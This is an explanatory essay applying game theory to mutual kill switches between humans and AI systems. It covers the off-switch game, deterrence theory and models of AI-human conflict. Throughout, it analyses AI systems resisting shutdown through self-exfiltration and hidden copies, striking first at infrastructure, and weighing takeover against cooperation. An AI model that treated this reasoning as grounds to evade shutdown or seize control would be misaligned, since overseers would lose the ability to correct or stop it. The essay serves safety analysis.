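# Mutual kill switches between humans and AI systems, and whether cooperation under them enforces itself

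## What is a mutual kill switch, and when does cooperation enforce itself?

A kill switch is the power to disable another party at will, whether or not it comes from a device built for that purpose. An engineer who can cut the electricity to a data centre holds a kill switch over the AI system running there. An AI system that could bring down a national power grid would hold one over the people who depend on that grid. A mutual kill switch exists when each of two sides can disable the other. The two sides are then mutually vulnerable, meaning that each can do the other decisive harm and neither can fully protect itself.

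People who remember the nuclear standoff of the Cold War may expect two sides that can ruin each other to behave carefully. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) reports Totschnig's contrary argument, made in 2025, that even a short period of mutual vulnerability could push humans and highly capable AI into competition, and possibly into war. Which expectation is right depends on what each side can do to the other, what it would gain by doing it, and what could make both keep an agreement that no court or police force can enforce.

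### Who holds the switch, and what it does

Humans alone may hold a kill switch, AI systems alone may hold one, or both may. The first arrangement is the familiar one. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". If AI systems alone held the switch, humans would survive only as long as the systems allowed it and would have no threat of their own to bargain with. Only the third arrangement, in which both hold a switch, requires each side to consider what the other might do in return.

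Disabling an AI system can mean several things. Pausing it stops the computation but leaves the stored model intact, so somebody can start it again. Deletion destroys the stored model, and is final only if no copy survives elsewhere. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article that models conflict between humans and AI, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also count retraining and total control as attacks, because a system with new goals no longer pursues its old ones. They also describe a milder-looking case, in which a company keeps an old model but "starves" it by giving nearly all the company's computers to a successor. All of these methods are complicated by self-exfiltration, in which a system sends copies of itself to machines beyond its owner's reach and can then survive the loss of any one copy.

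Humans could lose infrastructure, which they can rebuild, political control, which they may never regain, or their lives. Salib and Goldstein define an AI attack broadly, as any strategy that stops humans from pursuing their goals. The means they have in mind are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and drones. Human deaths are permanent, whereas an engineer can restore a model from a backup.

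Salib and Goldstein nevertheless expect both sides to aim for permanent results. An AI system that killed one chief executive for trying to shut it down would then face a much larger coalition, and humans who disabled a hostile system only temporarily should expect it to come back prepared. This argument is persuasive when each side expects the other to recover and strike, but it is much weaker when both expect a pause to end in a restart.

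### The one-way switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides the standard model of a switch controlled by a human. It examines what would give a machine a reason to leave its switch alone. A machine with any task has a reason to disable the switch, because it cannot finish the task once it is off. In the game, a robot considering an action can act at once and bypass the human, announce the action and wait, or turn itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or presses the switch. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is unsure how much the action is worth to her.

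Suppose, for example, that a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth minus 10. Acting at once is then worth 2 on average, and turning itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a rational human, the robot never does worse by waiting than by acting at once or turning itself off, and does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad for the human.

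The result needs both the uncertainty and the competent human. If the human in the example makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, and once *e* passes 0.4 the robot does better to act at once. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, it has nothing to learn by waiting, and the slightest chance of human error tips the balance. The paper's own example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which had better not offer its passenger a big red off switch. For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting comes to

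Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C),

where E[π′] measures how closely the human's permission tracks the action's real value and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and good human judgement raise Δ, while confidence lowers it. Designers cannot simply turn the uncertainty up, because a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants is also less useful.

Later work extended the model and found more exceptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out what the robot would choose for any pattern of belief and human error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) let each party see only part of the situation, and showed that this can give even an AI whose purpose is to assist the human new reasons to disable its switch.

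In all these games, though, the robot and the human want the same thing and differ only in what they know. A machine with its own goals learns nothing useful about those goals from a human's decision to press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when a robot has to treat the human's decision as a random event, waiting for it is never better than the robot's best alternative. A machine with its own goals would therefore need another reason to leave the switch alone, and that reason could only come from what the human side can offer or threaten.

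### Four outcomes, three games

Game theory studies situations in which each side's result depends on what both sides do. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own. For example, two drivers approaching each other on the left are in a Nash equilibrium, because if either one switched to the right, they would crash.

Suppose two sides can each keep the peace or attack. There are four possible outcomes, and how each side ranks them determines what kind of game they are in. The payoffs below are illustrative, and both sides face the same ones.

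| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| It attacks, the other keeps the peace | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| It keeps the peace, the other attacks | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both attack | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side scores one point more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if neither had attacked. The name comes from a story about two prisoners who can each get a lighter sentence by informing on the other. If both inform, both end up worse off than if they had kept silent.

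In the assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side does best to keep the peace if the other does and to attack if the other attacks. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can leave to catch a hare, and a hunter who expects his partner to leave should leave as well. The game has two stable outcomes, one good and one bad, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect each other to do.

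Chicken is named after the dare in which two drivers race towards each other. Each side wants to attack if the other will submit, but mutual attack is the worst result for both, so each would rather submit if the other will attack. The game has two equilibria in which neither side randomises, and in both of them one side attacks and the other submits.

Salib and Goldstein treat the default relation between humans and AI as a prisoner's dilemma, though they grant that others could model it as assurance or chicken. The choice matters because in an assurance game the two sides need only trust each other to cooperate, while in a prisoner's dilemma each side has a reason to attack even if it trusts the other completely.

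Only credible threats can change these payoffs. A threat is credible if the party making it would want to carry it out when the time came. If a man in a rowing boat threatens to sink it unless his companion rows, he is hard to believe because he would drown too. He would be easier to believe if he had the only life jacket on board.

### Why there is usually a deal to make

Two sides with opposed interests may still both prefer an agreement to a fight. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* explains this with a 1995 model from the political scientist James Fearon. Two sides dispute a pot of resources of size 1, and war destroys part of the pot and gives the rest to the winner. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the pot, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Peace leaves the whole pot to divide, so both sides prefer any split that gives each of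 them more than 0.4. These splits, in which each side gets between 0.4 and 0.6, make up the bargaining range.

The range also exists when the sides are unequally strong. If one side has only a 30% chance of winning, it expects 0.24 from war and its opponent expects 0.56, so the weaker side's share can lie between 0.24 and 0.44. The range is again 0.2 wide, which is the portion that war would destroy. More destructive weapons therefore widen the range. In a war that destroyed 80% of the pot, two evenly matched sides would expect 0.1 each, so they could agree on any split that gave each side between 0.1 and 0.9.

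Wars still happen, and Goldstein names two main reasons. First, the sides may disagree about the odds. If one side in the original example thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, it will want at least 0.64, while an opponent who thinks the odds are even will concede no more than 0.6. Second, they may face a commitment problem, in which an agreement that both prefer to conflict fails because one of them would later have reason to break it. The simple model also assumes that each side's chance of victory doesn't depend on who starts the war. That is a large assumption for kill switches, which may work best for whoever uses them first.

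### Agreements without an enforcer

Since no outside authority could hold both humans and powerful AI systems to a bargain, the bargain would have to enforce itself. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, the economist Telser (1980) wrote that each party to such an agreement decides for itself whether to continue, and stops if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. No third party judges violations or imposes penalties. Telser (1987) added in a later book chapter, *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, that the victim's only recourse after a violation is to end the agreement.

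Calculating present value requires discounting, which means counting later gains as worth less than immediate ones. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, 10 units next year are worth 9 today, and 10 units the year after are worth 8.1. The factor can represent impatience or the risk that the relationship will end before the gain arrives.

In the prisoner's dilemma in the table, played once a year, each side gets 3 points a year while both keep the peace. A side that breaks the peace gets 4 that year, a gain of 1. The other side then ends the arrangement, both attack from that point on, and the offender gets 1 point a year instead of 3. With a discount factor δ, that yearly loss of 2 has a present value of 2δ/(1 − δ). Under Telser's rule, the peace enforces itself when this loss is greater than the 1-point gain, which happens when δ is above 1/3. The loss is 18 points at δ = 0.9, so the peace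 holds, but only 0.5 at δ = 0.2, so it breaks.

Economists have applied the same reasoning to work and trade. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) studied unwritten agreements between firms and employees and found that the basic requirement is for continuing the relationship to be worth enough more than what the parties could get if it ended. Cooperation is self-enforcing in this sense when it lasts, even without goodwill, because each side does better by keeping to it than by breaking it.

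In Telser's theory, the victim can always walk away, and the offender then bears the loss year after year. That may not hold with a kill switch, because the victim of a successful first strike, an attempt to disable the other side before it acts, may be unable to do anything. Salib and Goldstein notice the same difficulty in a contract between humans and AI not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. The attacker could still be deterred by retaliation, if the victim keeps enough power to disable it after the strike, or by the loss of what a surviving partner would have gone on providing.

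### Which AI systems the question concerns

Salib and Goldstein limit their question to AI systems with three features that most software lacks: goals that conflict with human goals, strategic reasoning, and moderate power. The systems need not be conscious or malicious. Without conflicting goals, the situation is close to the Off-Switch Game. A system that reasons strategically anticipates what others will decide and plans around it. Without this ability, it would not foresee an attempt to shut it down or respond to a threat.

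Salib and Goldstein's classes of power closely match the three ways of distributing the switch. Humans can reliably control a low-power system however much its goals differ from theirs, so they alone hold a working switch. Salib and Goldstein put the systems in use in 2026 in this class. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to, so it alone holds a working switch. Moderate power covers the wide range in between, where abilities are roughly human-level, give or take a large margin. Such a system has some chance of escaping or ending human control, but it runs a real risk of losing everything in the attempt. A mutual kill switch can exist only with systems of moderate power.

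Like most models of war, Salib and Goldstein's treats "humans" and "AIs" as two single players. They argue that many copies of one AI system, with identical goals and the means to coordinate, would act much like one decision-maker. The simplification is harder to accept for humans because, as they acknowledge, the company that owns a troublesome system benefits from shutting it down, while any retaliation could fall on everybody else.

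## What game do two sides play when each can disable the other?

A small model that treats humans as one player and AI systems as another can show how the game between them depends on what a strike can achieve. Each side chooses to wait or to strike without knowing the other's choice. If both wait, each gets *v* = 100 from peace. A side that disables the other and escapes punishment gets *w* = 120, which is more than it gets from peace because it no longer shares computers, energy or anything else with a rival. A side that is disabled gets 0.

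A striker cannot count on the full 120, because the victim may survive long enough to disable it in return. A first strike also destroys the victim's power to retaliate with probability *s*. In this simplest version, a victim that can still retaliate always does, and the striker then gets 0 too. A strike on a waiting opponent is therefore worth *s* × *w* on average. If both sides strike, each has an even chance of being first, and the slower side gets 0, so each expects half of *s* × *w*.

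| Outcome for one side | In general | *s* = 0.9 | *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | *v* | 100 | 100 |
| It strikes, the other waits | *s* × *w* | 108 | 60 |
| It waits, the other strikes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both strike | *s* × *w* / 2 | 54 | 30 |

The model, its numbers and every result calculated from them are illustrations, not estimates of how humans or real AI systems would fare.

### Reliable and unreliable strikes

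When *s* is 0.9, a side that strikes a waiting opponent expects 108, compared with 100 from peace. If the opponent strikes too, striking brings 54 and waiting brings nothing. Striking is therefore better whatever the other side does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides strike and get 54 each, although each would get 100 if both waited.

When *s* is 0.5, the same strike is worth only 60. A side should now wait if it expects the other to wait, but it should still strike if it expects an attack, since 30 is better than 0. This is an assurance game, with a peaceful equilibrium worth 100 to each side and a violent one worth 30.

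In general, peace is an equilibrium only if *s* × *w* is at most *v*. With these values, *s* can be at most 100/120, or about 0.83. The size of the prize matters as much as the reliability of the strike. If *w* were 90, even a strike that never failed would be worth less than peace, so peace would be an equilibrium at every value of *s*. The violent equilibrium is harder to eliminate, because as long as a strike has any chance of success, a side that expects an attack does better to strike than to wait.

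The two sides may also differ in how well they can strike. Suppose that *s* is 0.9 for humans and 0.5 for the AI. The AI would keep the peace if humans did, but humans gain by striking. The AI expects this and strikes too, because striking gives it 30 instead of 0. Mutual attack is the only equilibrium, worth 54 to humans and 30 to the AI. Peace can be an equilibrium only if *s* is below the threshold for both sides.

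In chicken, a side gains by striking an opponent that submits but would rather submit than fight. The basic model lacks the second condition, because a fight never brings less than 0 and submission is therefore never better. Suppose, however, that simultaneous strikes, and only those, do extra damage that lowers each side's payoff by 60. At *s* = 0.9, a fight is then worth 54 − 60 = −6, and a side that expects an attack does better to submit. The chicken table in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* has the same structure. The winner gains 1, the side that gives way loses 1, and both lose 10 in a collision. At *s* = 0.5, the same extra damage would make waiting the better choice whatever the other side did.

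The game can also be Chicken if losing is less bad than in the model. An AI system that expects to be restarted after a pause might prefer the pause to a war. AI systems facing deletion and humans facing death have much less reason to submit.

### Why both sides might gain by attacking

In the published work, Salib and Goldstein make the most detailed case for a prisoner's dilemma. Each side in their model can attack or "ignore", which means leaving the other alone and getting on with its own goals. They give these payoffs:

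| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A side that attacks gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if its opponent is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if its opponent attacks. Mutual attack is therefore the only equilibrium, although it produces the lowest total, 2,000, compared with 6,000 for mutual peace and 5,000 for a one-sided attack. Salib and Goldstein stress that the outcome depends only on the order of the payoffs, not on the exact figures.

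They base that order on four assumptions. A successful attacker gains the resources that the loser would have used. Attacks also destroy value, through spending on weapons, collateral damage and the risk of a counterattack. Attacking is better than being attacked and having to defend. Finally, mutual attack wastes more than a one-sided attack does.

These assumptions do not by themselves produce a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a one-sided attack brought 2,500 instead of 5,000. The assumptions would still hold, since the attacker would gain the loser's resources, attacks would be costly, attacking would be better than being the victim, and mutual attack would leave the smallest total. But peace would now be worth more than attacking a peaceful opponent, which would make this an assurance game. Salib and Goldstein's result therefore also requires that what an attacker seizes be worth more than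 everything it loses by attacking.

Their argument for this claim starts from property law. The company that made an AI system owns it, along with all its time and everything it earns. Any effort the system puts into its own goals is a loss to the company. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would much rather run a replacement that shares 80%, and the old system occupies computers the new one could use. The AI has the same reason to regard human projects as a waste of resources. Legal penalties for bad behaviour would not deter it, because it already expects its owner to switch it off.

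This is a good argument that peace may be worth little to an owner who can easily replace the system. It is weaker when the system can hit back. Salib and Goldstein include the risk of counterattack in the attacker's payoff, but they fix that risk at a level that still leaves the attacker with 5,000. If the attacker faced an additional 40% chance of losing everything, its expected gain would fall to 0.6 × 5,000 = 3,000, the same as under peace. Any larger risk would turn their prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma over assurance or chicken partly because it is the hardest of the three to solve. That is a good reason to test a proposed remedy on it, but it isn't evidence that humans and AI face a prisoner's dilemma.

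Changing a single outcome can also produce a peace in which owners exploit AI systems. Salib and Goldstein consider a law that protects AI systems from deletion but lets their owners exploit them. An AI that obeys an exploitative owner then gets 1,500 and the owner gets 3,500, instead of 0 and 5,000 in the original game. The AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get from a fight, and the owner prefers 3,500 to the 3,000 it would get by leaving the AI alone. The only equilibrium is for the owner to exploit and the AI to obey. Strangely, kinder treatment would make humans less safe, because an AI that humans left alone could attack them and gain 5,000 instead of 3,000.

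That peace is also fragile. If a one-sided attack in the original game yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. But the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need more than 3,000 to make exploitation worthwhile, so the law could no longer divide the 3,999 to satisfy both. Salib and Goldstein turn instead to trade, which would raise the value of peace.

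### When the AI alone might gain

Humans may not want to disable an AI system that is useful to them. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) studies this situation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks. Humans either trust the AGI or try to shut it down pre-emptively, and the AGI either cooperates or fights. Saklakov describes most of the payoffs only in words, so the numbers in brackets below are added illustrations.

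| | AGI cooperates | AGI fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans trust** | Humans high (100), AGI high (100) | Humans very low (0), AGI gets the value of a takeover |
| **Humans pre-empt** | Humans moderate (40), AGI 0 | Humans low (10), AGI low |

In Saklakov's model, the human side has the preferences of an assurance game: it prefers to trust the AGI if it is cooperative and shut it down if it is hostile. The outcome then depends on the AGI's "confrontation incentive", which is the value of a takeover minus the value of continued cooperation. Saklakov calculates both values from a stream of discounted rewards, and claims that no stable peaceful equilibrium exists if the incentive is zero or positive.

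The claim is correct when the incentive is positive. If a takeover is worth 120 to the AGI, it gains 20 by fighting humans who trust it, so mutual trust cannot last. If a takeover is worth exactly 100, however, the AGI gains nothing by fighting, and humans would lose by pre-empting, since they would get 40 instead of 100. Neither side can improve its result by changing only its own choice, so peace is still a Nash equilibrium, contrary to Saklakov's theorem. He argues that an indifferent AGI might attack anyway and that humans would not take the chance. This is a good reason to call such a peace fragile, because even a small doubt could end it, but it does not rule out the equilibrium.

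Saklakov also concludes that conflict is inevitable once peace has failed, with the AGI fighting and humans pre-empting. This depends on what the AGI gets when both sides fight. If it gets 10, fighting is better than accepting a shutdown worth 0, and mutual conflict is an equilibrium. If it gets −10, it does better to accept the shutdown. But humans have no reason to shut down an AGI that isn't fighting, and once they trust it, it has a reason to attack. No pair of definite choices is then stable. With a takeover worth 120, the only equilibrium is for both sides to choose at random, with humans trusting one time in three and the AGI cooperating one time in seven. Both keep the peace only once in 21 times, which supports Saklakov's pessimism but doesn't make conflict certain.

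A more important limit is that Saklakov's AGI always succeeds if it attacks humans who trust it. In the small model, this means setting *s* to 1, which removes any threat of retaliation. Once retaliation is possible, an AGI can have a negative confrontation incentive without sharing any human values. With *w* = 120 and *s* = 0.5, its expected payoff from attacking is 60, which is 40 less than it gets from peace. Saklakov allows for this by noting that controls could make an attack likely to fail, but his conclusion focuses almost entirely on giving the AGI the right values.

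A negative incentive doesn't guarantee peace either. Saklakov's theorem shows only that a peaceful equilibrium can exist in that case, and he warns that humans may still strike first if they mistake a harmless AGI for a dangerous one.

The opposite imbalance, in which only humans gain by striking, helps explain a warning about attempts at control. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that writers on AI risk have concentrated on machines that pursue their assigned goals in harmful ways. He says they have neglected the possibility that an AGI could come to see humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. In his account, humanity and an AGI are vulnerable to each other, and this could lead to all-out war. He concludes that the search for ways to keep an AGI under control might cause the catastrophe it is meant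 to prevent.

An earlier conference abstract, Totschnig's *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists "prisoner's dilemma" among its keywords, but his warning does not depend on one, because fear can also lead to war in an assurance game. If humans and an AGI both start with *s* = 0.5, peace is an equilibrium. If engineers then improve the human off switch until the human *s* is 0.9, humans expect 108 from a strike. The AGI's own payoffs have not changed, and it would have kept the peace, but the improved switch means that it now has to strike first or risk getting nothing.

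In the same model, the warning would not hold in two cases. If disabling the AGI were worth only 90 to humans, because they would lose its services, they would have no reason to use even a perfect switch on a peaceful AGI, and peace would remain an equilibrium. Complete control would also prevent a war, since an AGI with no working weapon cannot fight one. The danger lies between these cases, when humans' ability to strike is good enough to tempt them but still leaves them exposed to the AGI's weapon.

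Much of the difference between Salib and Goldstein's account and Saklakov's comes from who they suppose would gain by attacking. Salib and Goldstein assume that both sides would, while Saklakov asks what happens if only the AGI would. Whether humans would gain depends largely on how useful the system is to them and how easily they could replace it. The answer for an AI depends on what it wants and how likely it is to survive the human response.

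### Companies, governments and rival AI systems

So far we have treated humans as one player and AI as another. Salib and Goldstein argue that law makes this simplification more realistic, because it coordinates people who would otherwise act separately. They expect that if an AI system resisted shutdown by harming people or escaping, governments would side with the company that owned it. An AI that foresaw this would have some reason to regard humanity as a single opponent.

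But people who would unite after an attack need not agree on whether to start one, and the company that owns the system does not bear most of the risk. When *s* = 0.5, humans as a whole expect only 60 from a strike and should keep the peace. Suppose the company holding the switch would get 120 if the strike went unpunished, and would still have 90 after retaliation that fell mainly on other people. It expects 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 90 = 105 from a strike, more than the 100 it gets from peace, so it strikes. To deter it, retaliation would have to leave it with less than 80. A threat against humanity as a whole may not deter the few people who can press the switch, unless others who would suffer from the retaliation can stop them.

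The danger also grows with the number of switches. If 20 companies and governments each had an independent 1% chance of striking in a given year, the chance that at least one would strike would be about 18%. Saklakov adds that rival human groups may distrust each other's use of an AGI as well as the AGI itself, and may compete for its allegiance. He suggests that jointly monitored off switches could help, since an AGI would have less to fear from a switch that no single group could press.

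Treating AI as one player raises similar problems. Besides the argument that identical copies would act together, Salib and Goldstein suggest that the first AGI might discourage investment in others, leaving only one. That is in tension with their own account of several companies racing to build such systems. Two AGIs with different goals might not act together. Saklakov points out that one might attack humans early to gain an advantage over the other. He conjectures that a single AGI with nothing to lose by attacking could destabilise relations among all the rest.

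Human retaliation could also reach AI systems that had done nothing. Salib and Goldstein cite work by Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organisation, which argues that humans might have to shut down the global internet to stop a rogue AI. That would disable peaceful systems too, so any that saw an attack coming would have a strong reason to prevent it or warn humans. If they learned of it too late, they might expect to be shut down anyway and have little to lose by joining in.

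## When does the ability to strike back prevent a first strike?

In the small model, peace can last only if a first strike has no more than an 83% chance of destroying the other side's ability to retaliate. A weapon that would not survive a first strike does little to prevent one, however destructive the weapon is. American strategists reached this conclusion in the late 1950s, when many people believed that nuclear weapons on both sides had made a major war almost impossible.

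In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND analyst Wohlstetter (1958) disputed that belief. He wrote that to deter an attack, a country has to be able to strike back in spite of it. A journalist had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a country with ten thousand missiles. But the attacker would aim at the bombers first, so the bombs might never reach it. Wohlstetter put the chance of any one of the bombers surviving at about one in a million, even if they stood at ten separate sites in very strong shelters.

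The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) made the same argument in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He compared nuclear rivals to gunfighters in the Old West. Either man could kill the other, but the one who fired first would probably live, so each had a reason to draw early and to fear that the other would. If both could be sure of living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by drawing first. Schelling concluded that a balance is stable only when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back. He therefore reasoned that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of survival.

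### How large a prize justifies a strike

The temptation to strike also depends on what the attacker could win and what it would suffer if it failed. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives this condition for a nuclear standoff:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

V is the prize, as distinct from *v*, the value of peace, and V* is the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile. π is the chance that the strike destroys the opponent's arsenal before it can retaliate, which corresponds to *s* in the small model. I is what the attacker loses by launching the strike, whether or not it succeeds, and D is the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails.

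The formula comes from comparing a strike with waiting. An attacker gains V with probability π, loses D with probability 1 − π, and loses I either way, so the expected value of a strike is πV − (1 − π)D − I. Tan sets the value of waiting at 0, because a credible threat of retaliation preserves the status quo. The threshold is the V at which the attacker is indifferent between the two.

Suppose I = 1 and D = 100. If the strike has a 50% chance of success, the prize has to be worth at least (1 + 50)/0.5 = 102 to justify it. If the chance is only 10%, the threshold rises to (1 + 90)/0.1 = 910. At 90%, it falls to about 12. Making the retaliation ten times as destructive, with D = 1,000, would raise that last threshold only to about 112, slightly above the 102 for the original weapon when the strike has a 50% chance of success.

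The same rule applies to the small model. Compared with peace, a successful striker gains 120 − 100 = 20 and an unsuccessful one loses 100. If the strike itself causes no further loss, the gain must exceed 100 to justify striking at *s* = 0.5, but only about 11 at *s* = 0.9. A gain of 20 therefore justifies a strike only in the second case.

### Why a race may be different

Tan argues that this logic fails when two rivals race to build AGI. In his model of the race, π is the chance that the AGI is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers want. The rival that deploys it first wins V if it is aligned, while the other gets little or nothing. If it is misaligned, both suffer the catastrophe D. Taking the loser's share of the prize as zero, the two payoffs are:

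- deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- let the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V is above I/π. With I = 1 and π = 0.5, a prize of just over 2 is enough, whether D is 100 or a million. But at D = 100, deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 102. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because rivals there rush to deploy a system even though they expect to lose by it. The region widens as D increases.

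He identifies two differences from the nuclear standoff. The winner of the race would dominate the loser so completely that the loser could not strike back. Also, a developer that waits is still exposed to its rival's mistakes, whereas a country that waits in a nuclear standoff can stay safe.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if you don't. If there were only a 90% chance of this, waiting would avoid the catastrophe some of the time, and the threshold in the example would rise from 2 to 12. At 50% it would be 52. Tan defends the assumption by saying he is describing a race already under way. He contrasts his model with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the winner's gain.

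If humans and AI systems hold kill switches over each other, either side could end up in a position similar to the one in Tan's race. A side that is certain it will be attacked gains nothing by waiting, so the threat of retaliation can deter only a side that thinks it will be safe if it waits.

### What has to survive on each side

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that any retaliatory force has to clear. He was writing about bombers and missiles, but the same hurdles apply to kill switches.

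| Hurdle | For an AI system | For humans |
|---|---|---|
| Running safely and affordably in peacetime | Hidden copies need computers and electricity | Manual cut-offs need trained staff |
| Surviving the attack | Copies or backups the attacker has not found | People and equipment that work without the damaged networks |
| Deciding to retaliate and passing on the order | A copy that is running, not just in storage | Officials who can reach one another and agree |
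| Reaching the target | Access to networks or machines | Access to data centres, power lines and supply routes |
| Getting past defences | Isolated and repaired computer systems | Guards, locks and automated defences |
| Doing enough damage | Harm that humans cannot quickly repair | Loss of the copies and computers that matter |

A retaliatory force has to clear all of these hurdles, so modest weaknesses compound. Suppose the victim of a strike has a 70% chance of clearing each of the last five. It then retaliates successfully only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If we count every failure as a loss of the power to retaliate, *s* is 0.83 and a strike is worth just under 100, so peace barely holds. With a 65% chance at each hurdle, a strike is worth 106 and peace breaks down. This calculation leaves out whether a victim that could retaliate would want to.

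Speed helps an AI system at the decision stage. A running copy might respond within seconds, while officials would first have to notice the attack, work out who was behind it and contact one another, perhaps after the attacker had already cut their networks. A stored backup lacks this advantage because it cannot decide anything until somebody or something starts it.

Billions of people live all over the world, so few attacks could reach them all. But survivors can retaliate only if they can still disable the AI. Schelling made a similar distinction between cities and weapons. Nobody can hide Chicago, and a defence with a 50% chance of saving it would be discouraging, but a defence that reliably saved a large part of the bomber force might be enough to deter an attack. The human equivalent of the bomber force might be crews who can cut the power to a data centre by hand, or who control its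 deliveries of fuel, chips and spare parts. Control over deliveries is useful only while the system still needs human suppliers.

More copies make a complete strike harder, as Schelling showed with missiles. Suppose a country needs about 100 missiles left after an attack, and each enemy missile has a 50% chance of destroying the missile it targets. If the country starts with 200, the enemy has to fire just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it starts with 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400.

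Under nuclear deterrence, a country's weapons are protected but its cities are exposed, so it can retaliate and still has a great deal to lose. A copy of an AI system is both the weapon and the thing the other side threatens to destroy. Copies that are hard to find therefore protect the system from human retaliation as well as from a human first strike.

The small model can show how these two effects work against each other. Suppose a human operation has a 90% chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others, whether humans are striking first or retaliating. One surviving copy is enough to retaliate in full or, if the AI attacked first, to receive the full 120. Suppose also that humans always survive an AI attack well enough to try to retaliate.

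| Copies | Chance that humans destroy them all | Human first strike is worth | AI first strike is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 108 | 12 |
| 2 | 81% | 97 | 23 |
| 10 | 35% | 42 | 78 |
| 18 | 15% | 18 | 102 |

Peace, still worth 100 to each side, is an equilibrium only when there are between 2 and 17 copies. Humans gain by striking if there is just one copy, and the AI gains by striking if there are 18 or more. If an AI attack left humans able to respond only half the time, the upper limit would fall to 10 copies.

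These figures probably overstate how much protection copies give. The copies may not be lost independently, because one password or software flaw could expose them all at once. In that case, 50 copies may be no safer than one. The example also assumes that an AI loses nothing as long as one copy survives. But an AI that needed thousands of data centres to pursue its goals would lose almost everything if only one hidden copy survived on a few rented computers. The threat of human retaliation could then deter it even if humans could not find every copy.

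### Why one exposed side is enough

At 18 copies, only the AI gains by striking a peaceful opponent, but humans who expect its attack will strike too, so the peace still ends. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) describes the same reasoning between states. If one state could destroy most of its rival's arsenal, the weaker one may launch first to avoid losing its weapons. The stronger state, expecting this, has another reason to launch.

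A side may therefore benefit when its enemy's means of retaliation are safe. Schelling thought this applied to submarines that carried nuclear missiles. The United States had to look for ways to detect Soviet submarines, he argued, because it could not let the Soviet Union find a method first, but it should hope that none existed. If Soviet leaders knew their submarines would survive an American attack, they had less reason to fear one and to strike first to prevent it.

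Schelling's argument applies only partly to AI systems. It was about weapons that could be protected without making the country that owned them any safer. Humans might be safer if an AI system had no reason to fear sudden deletion, but giving it enough hidden backups could also put it beyond retaliation, as the copies example shows.

He also distinguished weapons suited to retaliation from those suited to a first strike. The owner of a weapon that can survive an attack has no reason to hurry, but a weapon that would not survive has to be used early, and an enemy who knows this has a reason to attack even earlier. Secret access to a power grid could be such a weapon for an AI system, because it becomes useless once engineers find and close the security gap. Humans face the same pressure if their off switch works only until the system copies itself elsewhere.

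An AI system's hidden copies cannot deter humans who don't know they exist, but revealing where the copies are makes them easier to destroy. Schelling noticed a similar conflict in proposals for weapons inspections, since an inspector who can always see a country's retaliatory forces also knows where to attack them.

### Would an AI system mind being switched off?

All of these calculations assume that an AI system prefers peace to being disabled. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* starts from the well-known point that a machine cannot finish its task once it is off, or, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The paper also cites an experiment in which agents that learned by curiosity avoided dying in video games. Death only sent them back to the start, but they avoided it because the start had become too familiar.

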